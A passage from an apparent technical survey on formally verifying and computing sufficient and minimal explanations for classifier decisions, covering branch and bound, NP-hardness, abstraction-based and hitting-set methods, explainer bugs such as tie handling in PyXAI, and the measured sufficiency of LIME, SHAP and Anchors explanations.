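With {1} fixed, the calculated range includes negative scores. Such a range may contain scores that no input produces, so it does not by itself refute {1}. Running the network on (1,0,0) refutes {1}, because the score is −0.5.

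For a classifier with more than two classes, the verifier bounds the gap between the score of class $c$ and the highest score of any other class. If the gap is positive throughout the region, the explanation is sufficient.

Bounds can also leave a true explanation undecided. Take the function

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose a network subtracts one ReLU unit from another with the same input, then adds 0.1. The output is always 0.1, so a classifier that returns class 1 for positive values never changes its decision. Interval arithmetic can't prove this because it treats the two units as if they could have different inputs. Each unit has the range [0, 1], so the computed output range is [−0.9, 1.1], which includes negative values. An attack can't settle the question either, because no input changes the decision.

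Dividing the region tightens the lower bound. If the verifier cuts [0, 1] into $n$ equal pieces, the bound on each piece is $0.1 - 1/n$, so eleven pieces are enough for a proof. This takes far more computation with many features, since cutting each of ten features into eleven pieces gives about 26 billion combinations.

Linear bounds avoid the problem by expressing each unit's output in terms of $x$. On [0, 1], $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$, so the two terms cancel and leave 0.1. However, if $x$ can range from −1 to 1, each unit may be on or off. The best straight line above the ReLU is then $(x+1)/2$. Using $x/2$ as the line below it gives a lower bound of −0.4 on $g$, which leaves the check undecided.

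The verifier can split the problem according to whether a unit is on or off. Both units output $x$ when $x \ge 0$ and 0 when $x < 0$, so $g(x) = 0.1$ in each case, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a version that looks for a flipping input in each case and calculates bounds if it finds none. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the case again on another unit. It stops when it finds a flipping input, has proved every case, or runs out of time.

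With enough time, this procedure is exact for ReLU networks, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off. But $n$ undetermined units can produce up to $2^n$ cases.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

There is probably no way to avoid exponential growth for every network, and the reason comes from a hard problem in logic. Given a formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the problem is to decide whether setting each variable to 0 or 1 can make every clause true.

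The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c))$ outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Build one such unit for each clause, add their outputs and subtract 0.5. The score is positive if at least one clause is false and −0.5 if they are all true. Now take an instance that makes some clause false, so that it is in class 1. A flipping input is a choice of values that makes every clause true, and the empty explanation is sufficient exactly when no such choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast solver for this problem, which is the standard NP-complete problem. (If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, the proof needs extra units to rule out values in between.)

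The problem also belongs to NP because we can easily check a flipping input by running the network on it. Certifying that no flipping input exists is the complementary problem, and no known method gives a short proof in every case. Bassan and colleagues credit the NP-completeness result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021).

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier may still finish quickly on a particular network. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier work could compute guaranteed minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. Checking sufficiency takes only one query.

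### Checking larger networks

Recent methods gain speed by simplifying the network, reusing earlier work, accepting looser bounds or restricting the network's design. Most published times are for computing an explanation from scratch, which can take hundreds of queries per image, so checking one given explanation should be much faster.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues build a smaller, abstract network by merging neurons that behave similarly and replacing them with a range that covers their outputs. The abstract network produces a range of scores that always includes the original network's score. Any explanation that is sufficient for the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original.

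The three-feature network has just one hidden unit, but it can show the idea. Replace that unit with its full range, [0, 1]. With {3} fixed, the score still lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which certifies {3} without using the hidden unit. With {1,2} fixed, the range is [−0.5, 1.5], and the apparent counterexample is (1,1,0). But the original network gives this input a score of 0.5, so it does not flip the decision. The verifier then has to restore the hidden unit, which outputs 1 when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The range becomes [0.5, 1.5], and {1,2} is certified. (The researchers recalculate the ranges for each query, which would have avoided this particular false alarm.)

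The procedure starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time it finds a false counterexample. On a network for traffic signs (GTSRB), the average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. The average time to compute a full explanation also fell.

| Images | Full network | Abstract networks | Largest change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 0.01 |
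| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 0.001 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 0.01 |

The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. On a benchmark of medical safety texts, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, because the network for those texts has few nonlinear units to merge.

With abstraction, a sufficient explanation may fail the check on the smaller network. The check can be inconclusive even after all the neurons are restored, because the MNIST and GTSRB networks use sigmoid units. These are smooth curves, so the exact on-or-off splitting used for ReLU units does not work for them. The certificates also cover only very small changes.

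**Reusing earlier queries.** Queries about one instance all concern the same network and class, and differ only in which features are fixed. FaVeX, a program by De Palma and colleagues, uses this by saving the cases from one branch-and-bound search as a starting point for the next. Its attack also starts where the previous attack ended and varies only the newly freed features. Both techniques could help a tester find the smallest sufficient $k$ in a ranking.

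On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units, reusing cases cut the average time per explanation from 477 to 275 seconds, and the faster attack cut it to 55. With all its improvements, FaVeX took 30 seconds. Reusing cases did not help on the larger networks, where the same split is less likely to be useful twice.

| Network | ReLU units | Mean time per MNIST image | Largest change per pixel | Images |
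|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | 21 s | 0.1 | 100 |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 48 s | 0.2 | 100 |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | 613 s | 0.25 | 10 |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | 4,447 s | 0.25 | 3 |

(The counts for the two CNNs are for 32 × 32 color images, and they would be somewhat lower for MNIST. The result for the largest network is an average over only three images.)

The times for the CNNs also depend on using a weaker kind of explanation. With the ordinary definition and a limit of 60 seconds per query, computing an explanation for a CIFAR-10 image on CNN-7 took about seven hours. The explanations contained 731 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and every one of those pixels was included because a query timed out, without the verifier finding an input that changed the classification.

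FaVeX can instead mark such features as "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. This enlarges the region and makes flipping inputs easier to find. On the same images, FaVeX took under two hours and found flipping inputs for 467 of the 733 pixels in the average explanation, leaving 266 unknown.

The 467 pixels may not all be needed, though, because the flipping inputs may also change the unknown pixels. De Palma and colleagues' nine-feature example shows this. The ordinary method returns {6,7,9}, which is sufficient. The new method returns {6,7,8,9}, with feature 7 unknown. It lists feature 8 as able to flip the decision, but only because feature 7 is also free to vary. The full set is certified, but {6,8,9} on its own is undecided.

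**Accepting looser bounds.** *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates a linear bound on the score and adds up how much each free feature could lower it, so it can free many features at once. Freeing them together after testing each one separately would not be safe. In the three-feature network, any one feature can vary without flipping the decision, but varying all three together can flip it.

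ReLU is never negative, so that network satisfies $s \ge x_3 - 0.5$. At the instance (1,1,1), this bound equals 0.5, and varying features 1 and 2 cannot lower it, so both can be free. This certifies {3}. ReLU is also never below its input, which gives another valid bound, $s \ge x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$. This bound equals 1.5 at the instance, and each feature can lower it by 1, so any one feature can be free. Leaving feature 3 free certifies {1,2}. Neither bound certifies both explanations, so a verifier that uses only one bound will leave a sufficient explanation undecided.

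FAME is faster than VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses an exact verifier. On a convolutional network for MNIST, FAME found explanations averaging 122 pixels in 5.6 seconds, while VeriX+ found explanations of 160 pixels in 57 seconds. When Boumazouza and colleagues used VeriX+ to finish FAME's explanations, the average fell to 114 pixels and the total time rose to 34 seconds. In these tests, pixels could change by at most 0.05.

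The FAME paper describes its explanations as consistently smaller than those from VeriX+, but its results include an exception. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 333 pixels and VeriX+'s averaged 313, although FAME took 5 seconds and VeriX+ took 56. FAME also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on CIFAR-10. Without an exact solver at the end, FAME's explanations are sufficient but may include unnecessary features.

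Sufficiency is easier to check for a neural additive model, which has a small network for each feature and adds their outputs. A verifier can calculate how far the network for each feature outside the explanation could lower the score, then add these amounts. If the total is less than the instance's margin, the explanation is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues used this structure to find the smallest sufficient sets for three tabular datasets. On breast cancer data, their method took an average of 36 seconds, while a standard search took about 635 seconds and returned larger sets. On HELOC, a credit dataset, their method again returned smaller sets but took 318 seconds, compared with 146 or 250 for the standard search, depending on the order of the features.

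Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples reduced the time to between 5 and 7 seconds, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip even in a function of one input.

These models can't represent interactions between features. Refaeli and colleagues allow small groups of features to share a network. The three-feature network has this form, with features 1 and 2 in one group and feature 3 in another. At (1,1,1), its margin is 1.5. Varying feature 1, feature 2 or both can lower the score by 1, as can varying feature 3.

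| Explanation | Largest drop from features 1 and 2 | Largest drop from feature 3 | Total | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| {1,2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

This calculation is exact because the groups do not overlap. When groups do overlap, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test that allows a shared feature to take a different value in each group. Any explanation that passes this test is sufficient, but some sufficient explanations fail it. In their example, the score is $f_{12}(x_1,x_2) + f_{23}(x_2,x_3)$ and only feature 2 is free. The two terms are −2 and 3 when $x_2 = 0$, and 3 and −2 when $x_2 = 1$. The score is 1 either way, so {1,3} is sufficient. But if $x_2$ can take a different value in each term, the total can fall to −4, and {1,3} fails the test.

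Allowing more features to interact can make a model more accurate but harder to check. On bike rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with groups of up to two features to 93.0% with groups of up to four. The method solved every instance for groups of two and three, but had much more trouble with groups of four. The owner must also train a model with this structure, so the method cannot check an explanation of an existing network that lacks it.

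### When the checker is wrong

Anyone can confirm a refutation by running the classifier on the input that flips the decision. A certificate that the explanation is sufficient is harder to confirm, because a bug in the verifier can cause it to miss such inputs.

Ties are a common source of errors in checking explanations. For example, suppose a random forest has two trees, where one votes for class 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and the other if $x_3 = 1$. At (1,1,1), both vote for class 1. With only feature 1 fixed, setting $x_3 = 0$ produces a tie. If the forest assigns ties to class 0, {1} is not sufficient, but a checker that assigns ties to class 1 would wrongly accept it.

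Huang, Izza and colleagues reported a bug like this in PyXAI, a library that computes formal explanations for tree-based models, in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They reported that some of its explanations were not sufficient and many more were not minimal. PyXAI's developers agree in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* that the library mishandled ties in random forests with two classes, and that this sometimes led to incorrect explanations. They have fixed the bug, and add that such cases do not seem frequent and would probably be rarer with more trees.

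The same issue can arise in published papers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* defines a sufficient explanation for an abstract network in a way that allows a tie between the original class and another. The certificate in *FAME* also allows a tie, even though the paper defines robustness as requiring the original class to score strictly higher. Exact ties are rare when scores are real numbers, but a forest with an even number of trees can easily produce them.

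The developers dispute most of the other reported errors because PyXAI defines an explanation differently. Huang and colleagues' definition, which Marques-Silva (2026) also gives, fixes features at the instance's exact values. PyXAI's explanations consist of conditions that appear in the trees, such as "age is over 5".

Their example has two features, a patient's age and whether the patient has had a certain vaccine. The forest returns the positive class if the patient is over 5 and either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, PyXAI gives two explanations:

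- The patient is over 5 and no older than 30.
- The patient is over 5 and unvaccinated.

Under the definition based on exact values, {age} is the only minimal explanation, because fixing the age at 25 guarantees the decision. The set {age, vaccine} is sufficient but not minimal, so PyXAI's second explanation counts as an error. But that explanation also covers an unvaccinated 40-year-old, which "age is 25" does not. The developers argue that this extra generality can help a doctor notice a bad rule. If the medicine is unsafe for children, a doctor can see that something is wrong from "over 5" but not from "age is 25".

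Their argument about minimality is good, since neither explanation in that example is redundant under PyXAI's definition. But the bug with ties affected sufficiency itself, and a different definition does not excuse it.

The developers also attribute two of the reported errors in contrastive explanations to a missing "domain theory", the rules that connect the conditions. If "over 5" and "over 30" are separate yes-or-no variables, a solver needs a rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5. Otherwise it may allow a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. According to the developers, PyXAI does not return the two incorrect explanations when these rules are active.

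A tester using such a library should therefore find out which definition it uses, whether the domain theory is active and how it handles ties. Running it on a classifier small enough to check on every input can reveal mistakes in all three. For larger classifiers, the tester can keep running attacks on explanations that the library has certified. A single input that meets an explanation's conditions but is confirmed to change the classifier's decision proves the certificate wrong.

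## Repairing a failed explanation and finding a smallest one

A refuted explanation lacks at least one feature it needs. The tester can add features until it is sufficient, or discard it and compute a sufficient set from scratch. Either way, the result may be larger than necessary, so the tester also needs ways to remove redundant features and find how small a sufficient set can be.

### Deleting redundant features

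The usual way to compute a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and try deleting them one at a time. After each deletion, a verifier checks whether the remaining features are still sufficient. If they are not, the procedure restores the deleted feature. Ignatiev and colleagues applied this procedure to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still builds on it.

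The result depends on the order of the deletions. Here is the three-feature network at (1,1,1) again.

| Order | First deletion leaves | Second attempt leaves | Third attempt leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | {1,2}, sufficient | {2}, not sufficient, so 1 goes back | {1}, not sufficient, so 2 goes back | {1,2} |
| 1, 2, 3 | {2,3}, sufficient | {3}, sufficient | empty set, not sufficient, so 3 goes back | {3} |

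Both results are minimal, but only {3} is minimum.

One pass is enough, because if removing a feature makes an explanation insufficient now, removing it later, when fewer features remain, will too. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show that this reasoning can fail for circuits, which are parts of a network meant to reproduce the whole network's behavior. In their example, the whole network outputs $x_2$, and a circuit combines three components by exclusive-or, with outputs $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so deleting any one component breaks the circuit, but deleting both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works.

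The order in which pixels are deleted can decide what an image's explanation looks like. Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. When they deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the bottom of the image remained. That explanation is logically correct but tells a user little about the digit. Deleting the pixels far from the center first, or the dark pixels first, gave different explanations of the same decisions. The explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, so a user shouldn't infer much from which pixels remained.

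Bassan and Katz try to delete the features with the lowest LIME scores first, hoping that most of those deletions succeed. They also reuse inputs that flip the decision to avoid hard queries. Suppose deletion has freed feature 3 of the network and then fails to free feature 1, because the verifier returns (0,1,0). Bassan and Katz keep $x_3 = 0$ from that input, restore $x_1$ to 1 and vary only $x_2$, which makes the search easy. The input (1,0,0) flips the decision, so feature 2 must stay as well.

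With this and their other shortcuts, Bassan and Katz determined the status of 40.4% more MNIST pixels in an hour than the plain procedure did, and their explanations were 9.7% smaller.

### The implicit hitting set loop

A good order makes a small explanation more likely but does not guarantee a smallest one. *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that does, for collections of sets too large to write down. It relies on a program, here the verifier, that can take any candidate and return a set that the candidate misses.

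1. Compute a minimum hitting set $H$ for the changed sets found so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether $H$ is sufficient.
3. If the verifier certifies $H$, return it. If the verifier returns a flipping input, add its changed set to the collection and go back to step 1.

A run on the network might look like this:

| Round | Changed sets so far | Candidate $H$ | Verifier's answer | New changed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
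| 1 | none | empty set | refuted by (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {1,2,3} | {1} | refuted by (1,0,0) | {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3}, {2,3} | {2} | refuted by (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
| 4 | {1,2,3}, {2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | certified | |

When several hitting sets tie for smallest, this run uses the one with the lowest number. If it had chosen {3} in round 2, it would have finished after two queries.

If $H$ is sufficient, it is a minimum explanation. Every sufficient set hits all the changed sets, including those found so far. Since $H$ is a smallest set that hits those found so far, no sufficient set can have fewer elements. The loop must end because each refutation adds a changed set that $H$ missed. This set differs from all the earlier ones, which $H$ hits, and there are at most $2^m - 1$ changed sets.

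By the same argument, the size of $H$ in any round is a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, even if the loop never finishes. A tester can compare this bound with the size of an explanation found by deletion. If deletion has already returned {3}, the loop can stop after its first flipping input, because hitting {1,2,3} takes at least one feature and {3} has only one. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes a similar loop for general optimization problems. That loop runs until the lower bound equals the objective value of the best known solution.

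Every candidate before the loop's last round fails, so stopping the loop early yields no usable explanation unless one is available from elsewhere. But deletion can stop at any time and still return a sufficient set.

### Why a smallest explanation is hard to find

Computing a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, even with a complete list of the sets. Finding a smallest explanation is also NP-hard. For any collection of sets of features, we can define a classifier that changes its decision exactly when all the features in at least one of those sets change. The smallest explanations of that decision are the minimum hitting sets of the collection.

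This is true even of simple classifiers. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) shows how to build a decision tree whose minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of a given collection. With a decision tree, a program can easily check whether an explanation is sufficient by looking at each leaf in turn, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing the features.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves a similar result for classifiers that give an input the class of the most similar stored examples. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a graph that includes at least one end of every line. Vertex cover is the hitting set problem for sets of two elements, so finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard even if every contrastive explanation (CXp) contains only two features.

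For neural networks, checking a single candidate is already NP-complete. Finding a smallest explanation is probably harder, because it requires determining whether there is a small set of features that, when fixed, leaves no input that flips the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues place this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Deletion needs one query per feature, whereas the loop may need exponentially many.

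### Running times

Ignatiev and colleagues compared deletion with the loop on twelve tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The averages for four of the datasets show the range of results.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal explanation | Time | Minimum explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 features | 0.13 s | 3.46 features | 0.25 s |
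| Cleve (heart disease) | 13 | 8.62 features | 0.32 s | 7.89 features | 5.14 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 features | 0.06 s | 9.39 features | 2.89 s |
| Australian (credit) | 14 | 8.79 features | 0.33 s | unfinished | |

On three datasets, the loop could not explain every instance within the 30 minutes allowed for each. On MNIST, it did not find a minimum explanation for any image within an hour, while deletion took an average of 53 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the overall advantage of minimum explanations "seems questionable".

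That conclusion may not hold for other kinds of problem. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* explains sequences of up to 14 moves by an agent on a grid, with eight features per move. Minimal explanations had 18 features on average and minimum ones had 7, which is a large improvement for the reader. The best method for minimum explanations lists all the CXps, then computes one hitting set, so it needs no certifying query. It took 39 seconds on average and solved 99.7% of the cases. The loop solved 29.8% and took 405 seconds on those. But the listing method also had the advantage of examining the sequence step by step, while the loop had to treat it as one very large network.

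La Malfa and colleagues found that the loop often failed to finish on their text classifiers, so they added sparse attacks. Whenever the verifier refutes a candidate, the attack routine searches for many inputs that flip the decision by changing only a few words, and the loop adds the changed set from each one at once. This reduces the number of verifier queries and keeps the added sets small. If an attack on the three-feature network supplies {1,3} and {2,3} at the start, {3} is the only minimum hitting set, and the loop needs one query instead of four.

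The table gives times in seconds for five short texts, with a limit of two hours.

| Text | Loop alone | Loop with attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | timeout | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| Tweet about a day of chores | timeout | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
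| Tweet asking for a reply | timeout | 159.11 | 930.83 |

La Malfa and colleagues chose these texts to show what the attacks could do, so the gains are probably larger than usual.

The last column is for a different algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can vary without flipping the decision. It picks a word, tries both letting it vary and keeping it fixed, and abandons any branch that can't beat the best result so far. It was faster than the loop on three of the five texts, and on one of them it took less than half a second where the loop with attacks took 25 minutes. In a separate comparison, it was on average about eight times faster at the smallest radius and 1.4 times faster at the largest. The times varied so much that these averages are only a rough guide. On the last tweet, the loop was almost six times faster. A tester with two processors could run both algorithms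 at the same time and take whichever answer comes first.

Computing the hitting sets can also be the slowest step. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016), which describes the logic algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues adapted, reports that the algorithm spends most of its running time on this step. The algorithm shrinks each counterexample before adding it to the collection, but tries to remove only a fifth of the elements to limit the time this takes.

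### Repair by keeping the original features

Computing a new explanation from scratch may discard every feature the heuristic explainer returned. La Malfa and colleagues instead keep those features and look for the smallest extension that is sufficient. The only change to the loop is that every candidate must contain the original features. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* proves that the argument for minimum size still holds under extra conditions like this one, as long as each candidate is a smallest hitting set that meets them.

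In the network, the smallest repairs of {1} are {1,2} and {1,3}, since {2,3} is the only changed set without feature 1. But feature 1 is redundant in {1,3} because {3} is sufficient alone. If the tester then deletes feature 1, none of the original explanation is left.

A repair always exists, since the full set of features is sufficient. The smallest repair adds at most as many features as a minimum explanation contains, because adding every feature in a minimum explanation to the original features would be enough.

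*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* gives a test for whether the original features can all belong to one minimal explanation. For each original feature, we choose a CXp that contains it and exclude that CXp's other features from the explanation. If some choice excludes none of the original features and the remaining features are still sufficient, applying deletion to them will produce a minimal explanation that keeps all the original ones. The only CXp containing feature 1 is {1,3}. Excluding feature 3 leaves {1,2}, which is sufficient, so {1,2} is a minimal repair. For the pair {1,3}, the same step would exclude feature 3, which has to be kept, so no minimal explanation contains both features.

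### Repair by deletion

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, use deletion instead. Their procedure starts with all the features and tries to delete those in the original explanation last, when few others remain to make them redundant. This requires only one query per feature, but it can still delete the original features. For example, a repair of {1} that tries the features in the order 3, 2, 1 ends at {1,2}, but the order 2, 3, 1 deletes feature 1 and ends at {3}.

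The example uses a small boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins" as the explanation for "reptile". A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

The model has one tree per class and each tree uses one feature, so this repair is easy to check. The reptile score is 0.029 for venomous animals and −0.0445 for others. Feathers would raise the bird score to 0.2853, higher than either. Milk, fins, six legs or the lack of a backbone would also let another class win, so every sufficient set must rule these out. Once they are ruled out, fixing either the tail or the venom guarantees "reptile", because the amphibian score is 0.0079 for animals without a tail and −0.0547 for those with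 one. This animal therefore has two minimal explanations, with six features each.

No tree tests hair or teeth, so no minimal explanation can include them. Forcing all the original conditions to stay would give an eight-feature explanation, with two features the model never uses. But that repair would only add four features, while the published one adds four and removes two. Forced inclusion makes sense if the user has already seen the original explanation and wants to know what was missing. Repair by deletion is better if the original features may be irrelevant.

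Ignatiev and colleagues repaired explanations from Anchors for boosted trees with 50 trees per class. When an explanation was already sufficient, they refined it by trying to delete features. The sizes in the table are averages over repaired and refined explanations together.

| Dataset | Features | Size from Anchors | Minimal size | Minimum size | Repair to minimal | Minimum from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
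| Census income | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.41 s | 1.58 s |
| Lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.23 s | 0.37 s |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 s | 1.18 s |
| COMPAS | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.12 s | 0.23 s |
| German credit | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.26 s | 63.02 s |

On German credit data, minimal explanations were about 43% longer than minimum ones, but finding a minimum explanation took over seven times as long. On the lending data, minimal explanations were already almost as short as minimum ones.

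Refinement was faster than repair on four of the five datasets, most clearly on German credit data, where it took 1.89 seconds. It has fewer features to test because it starts from the explanation rather than the whole instance. But refinement can only find subsets of the original explanation. It reduces {2,3} to {3} but leaves {1,2} unchanged, because {3} is not a subset of {1,2}.

### Bounding the size of the smallest explanation

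When finding a minimum explanation would take too long, a tester can still find out how far a given explanation might be from the minimum. Bassan and Katz run two searches in parallel. One deletes features, and the size of the sufficient set it has reached is an upper bound on the minimum size. The other looks for single features, and then pairs, that can flip the decision.

Every explanation must contain each single feature that can flip the decision. It must also contain at least one feature from each of the pairs, which never include those single features. The pairs form a graph with features as points, so a minimum vertex cover gives the number of extra features that an explanation needs:

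$$\text{lower bound} = |\text{single features}| + |\text{minimum vertex cover of the pairs}|$$

The bound remains valid even if the search has found only some of the pairs. The three-feature network has no single-feature sets, only the pairs {1,3} and {2,3}. Feature 3 is in both, so the lower bound is 1. If deletion ended at {3}, then {3} is a minimum explanation because its size equals the lower bound. If deletion ended at {1,2}, the tester knows only that {1,2} is at most twice as large as necessary.

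The pairs speed up deletion too. Once feature 3 is free, features 1 and 2 must both stay, and no further queries are needed.

After an hour, the average ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound was 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's comparison of pixels with bundles lists 1.23 for Fashion-MNIST instead. Some of the gap between the bounds on MNIST comes from unfinished runs, in which deletion had not yet tested every feature.

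These ratios may be too optimistic. Bassan and Katz computed the vertex cover with a fast approximate algorithm, whose result can be up to twice the minimum, and they don't mention correcting for this. The usual algorithm picks a pair that has no member in the cover yet, adds both members, and repeats. On the network, it might pick {1,3} and add both features, which also covers {2,3}. Using this cover's size as the lower bound gives 2, but {3} is an explanation of size 1. If deletion had ended at {1,2}, the upper bound would also be 2, and the tester would wrongly conclude that {1,2} was a minimum explanation.

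For a sound lower bound, the tester has to halve the size of the approximate cover. The pairs the algorithm picks share no features, so any cover must include at least one feature from each pair, while the approximate cover includes both. The count of single features does not need halving. If the published ratios used the full cover, halving it would at most double them, to 3.22 and 2.38. The change would be smaller where single features make up much of the lower bound, and Bassan and Katz report finding many of them on MNIST.

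Bassan and Katz also propose extending the bound to triples and larger sets by adding up the sizes of separate minimum hitting sets, one for each set size. This can also overstate the minimum. Suppose the only CXps are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Their separate minimum hitting sets have one feature each, so the bound is two, but feature 1 alone hits both CXps. A sound bound requires a single minimum hitting set for all the changed sets together, which the implicit hitting set loop computes in every round.

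## How heuristic explainers have scored

Since 2019, researchers have tested explanations from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and a similar tool called SIS for sufficiency. In most tests, more than half of the explanations failed, but the results varied widely. Anchors' explanations were sufficient in 97% of cases on one lending dataset but only 0.3% on a German credit dataset.

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues screened explanations from Anchors against a pool of stored rows. The sufficiency rates below instead come from running one query per explanation on a verifier or logic solver. When the query finishes, it gives the same result as a check against a complete pool of contrastive examples.

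### Image networks in 2025

The most recent rates come from *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, in which Bassan and colleagues ran Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets) on 100 images each from MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Both methods return a set of pixels, so there were no scores to convert. Pixels outside the set could change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
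|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% sufficient, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Deletion with a verifier, full network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Deletion with a verifier, abstract networks | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |
| Average size with abstract networks | 204 of 784 pixels | 308 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

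(The sizes come from runs with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Longer runs can shrink the explanations further.)

Anchors was much faster than the verified methods, but SIS was sometimes slower. On MNIST, SIS took more than twice as long as computing an explanation with abstract networks and proving it sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues don't report the sizes of the explanations from Anchors and SIS, so it's hard to tell whether the explanations had too few pixels or the wrong ones. The GTSRB data mark where the traffic sign is in each image, and 93% of the pixels in the verified explanations lay inside that region, compared with 60% for Anchors. This suggests that Anchors often chose the wrong pixels, although a network can also rely on pixels outside the sign.

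Some of the failures may be undecided cases. The verifier, CORA, relies on bounds, and the published figures don't separate refuted explanations from those that CORA could not certify.

The lowest rates were on CIFAR-10, even though its pixels could change only a tenth as much as those in the other datasets. Bassan and colleagues chose the smaller limit because they found the CIFAR-10 network "not very robust". The rates therefore depend on both the explainer and how easily the network's decision changes.

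In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) measured how closely the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP agree with formal explanations. They trained boosted trees to detect attacks in network traffic, using 18 features. The average rank correlation with the formal explanations was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

These correlations are weak evidence about sufficiency because they depend on which formal explanation the program returns. Jemaa and colleagues give every feature in the formal explanation rank 1 and every other feature the next rank. For the three-feature network at (1,1,1), SHAP ranks feature 3 first and features 1 and 2 tied for second. Its correlation is 1 if the formal explanation is {3} and −1 if it is {1,2}, even though both are abductive explanations (AXps) of the same decision.

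They also ran each method twice on the same inputs. SHAP gave identical rankings both times, but LIME's rankings changed every time. A sufficiency rate for LIME therefore describes only one run, and another run could give different explanations.

### High precision with few sufficient explanations

La Malfa and colleagues found even lower rates for Anchors in 2021, on networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. They selected 40 texts from each dataset and let words outside the explanation take any value in a box around their nearest neighbors. An explanation counted as robust, meaning sufficient for those permitted changes, if no point in the boxes changed the class.

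| Network | Texts | Neighbors per word | Average precision | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Tweets | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Tweets | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Explanations with a precision above 0.97 could nearly all fail because a single exception makes an explanation insufficient. Even a precision of 0.996 allows four exceptions in every thousand sampled texts.

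The two columns also cover different inputs. Anchors took its replacement words from a language model, while the boxes include points that don't correspond to any word. If only such points change the class, an explanation has precision 1 but is not robust.

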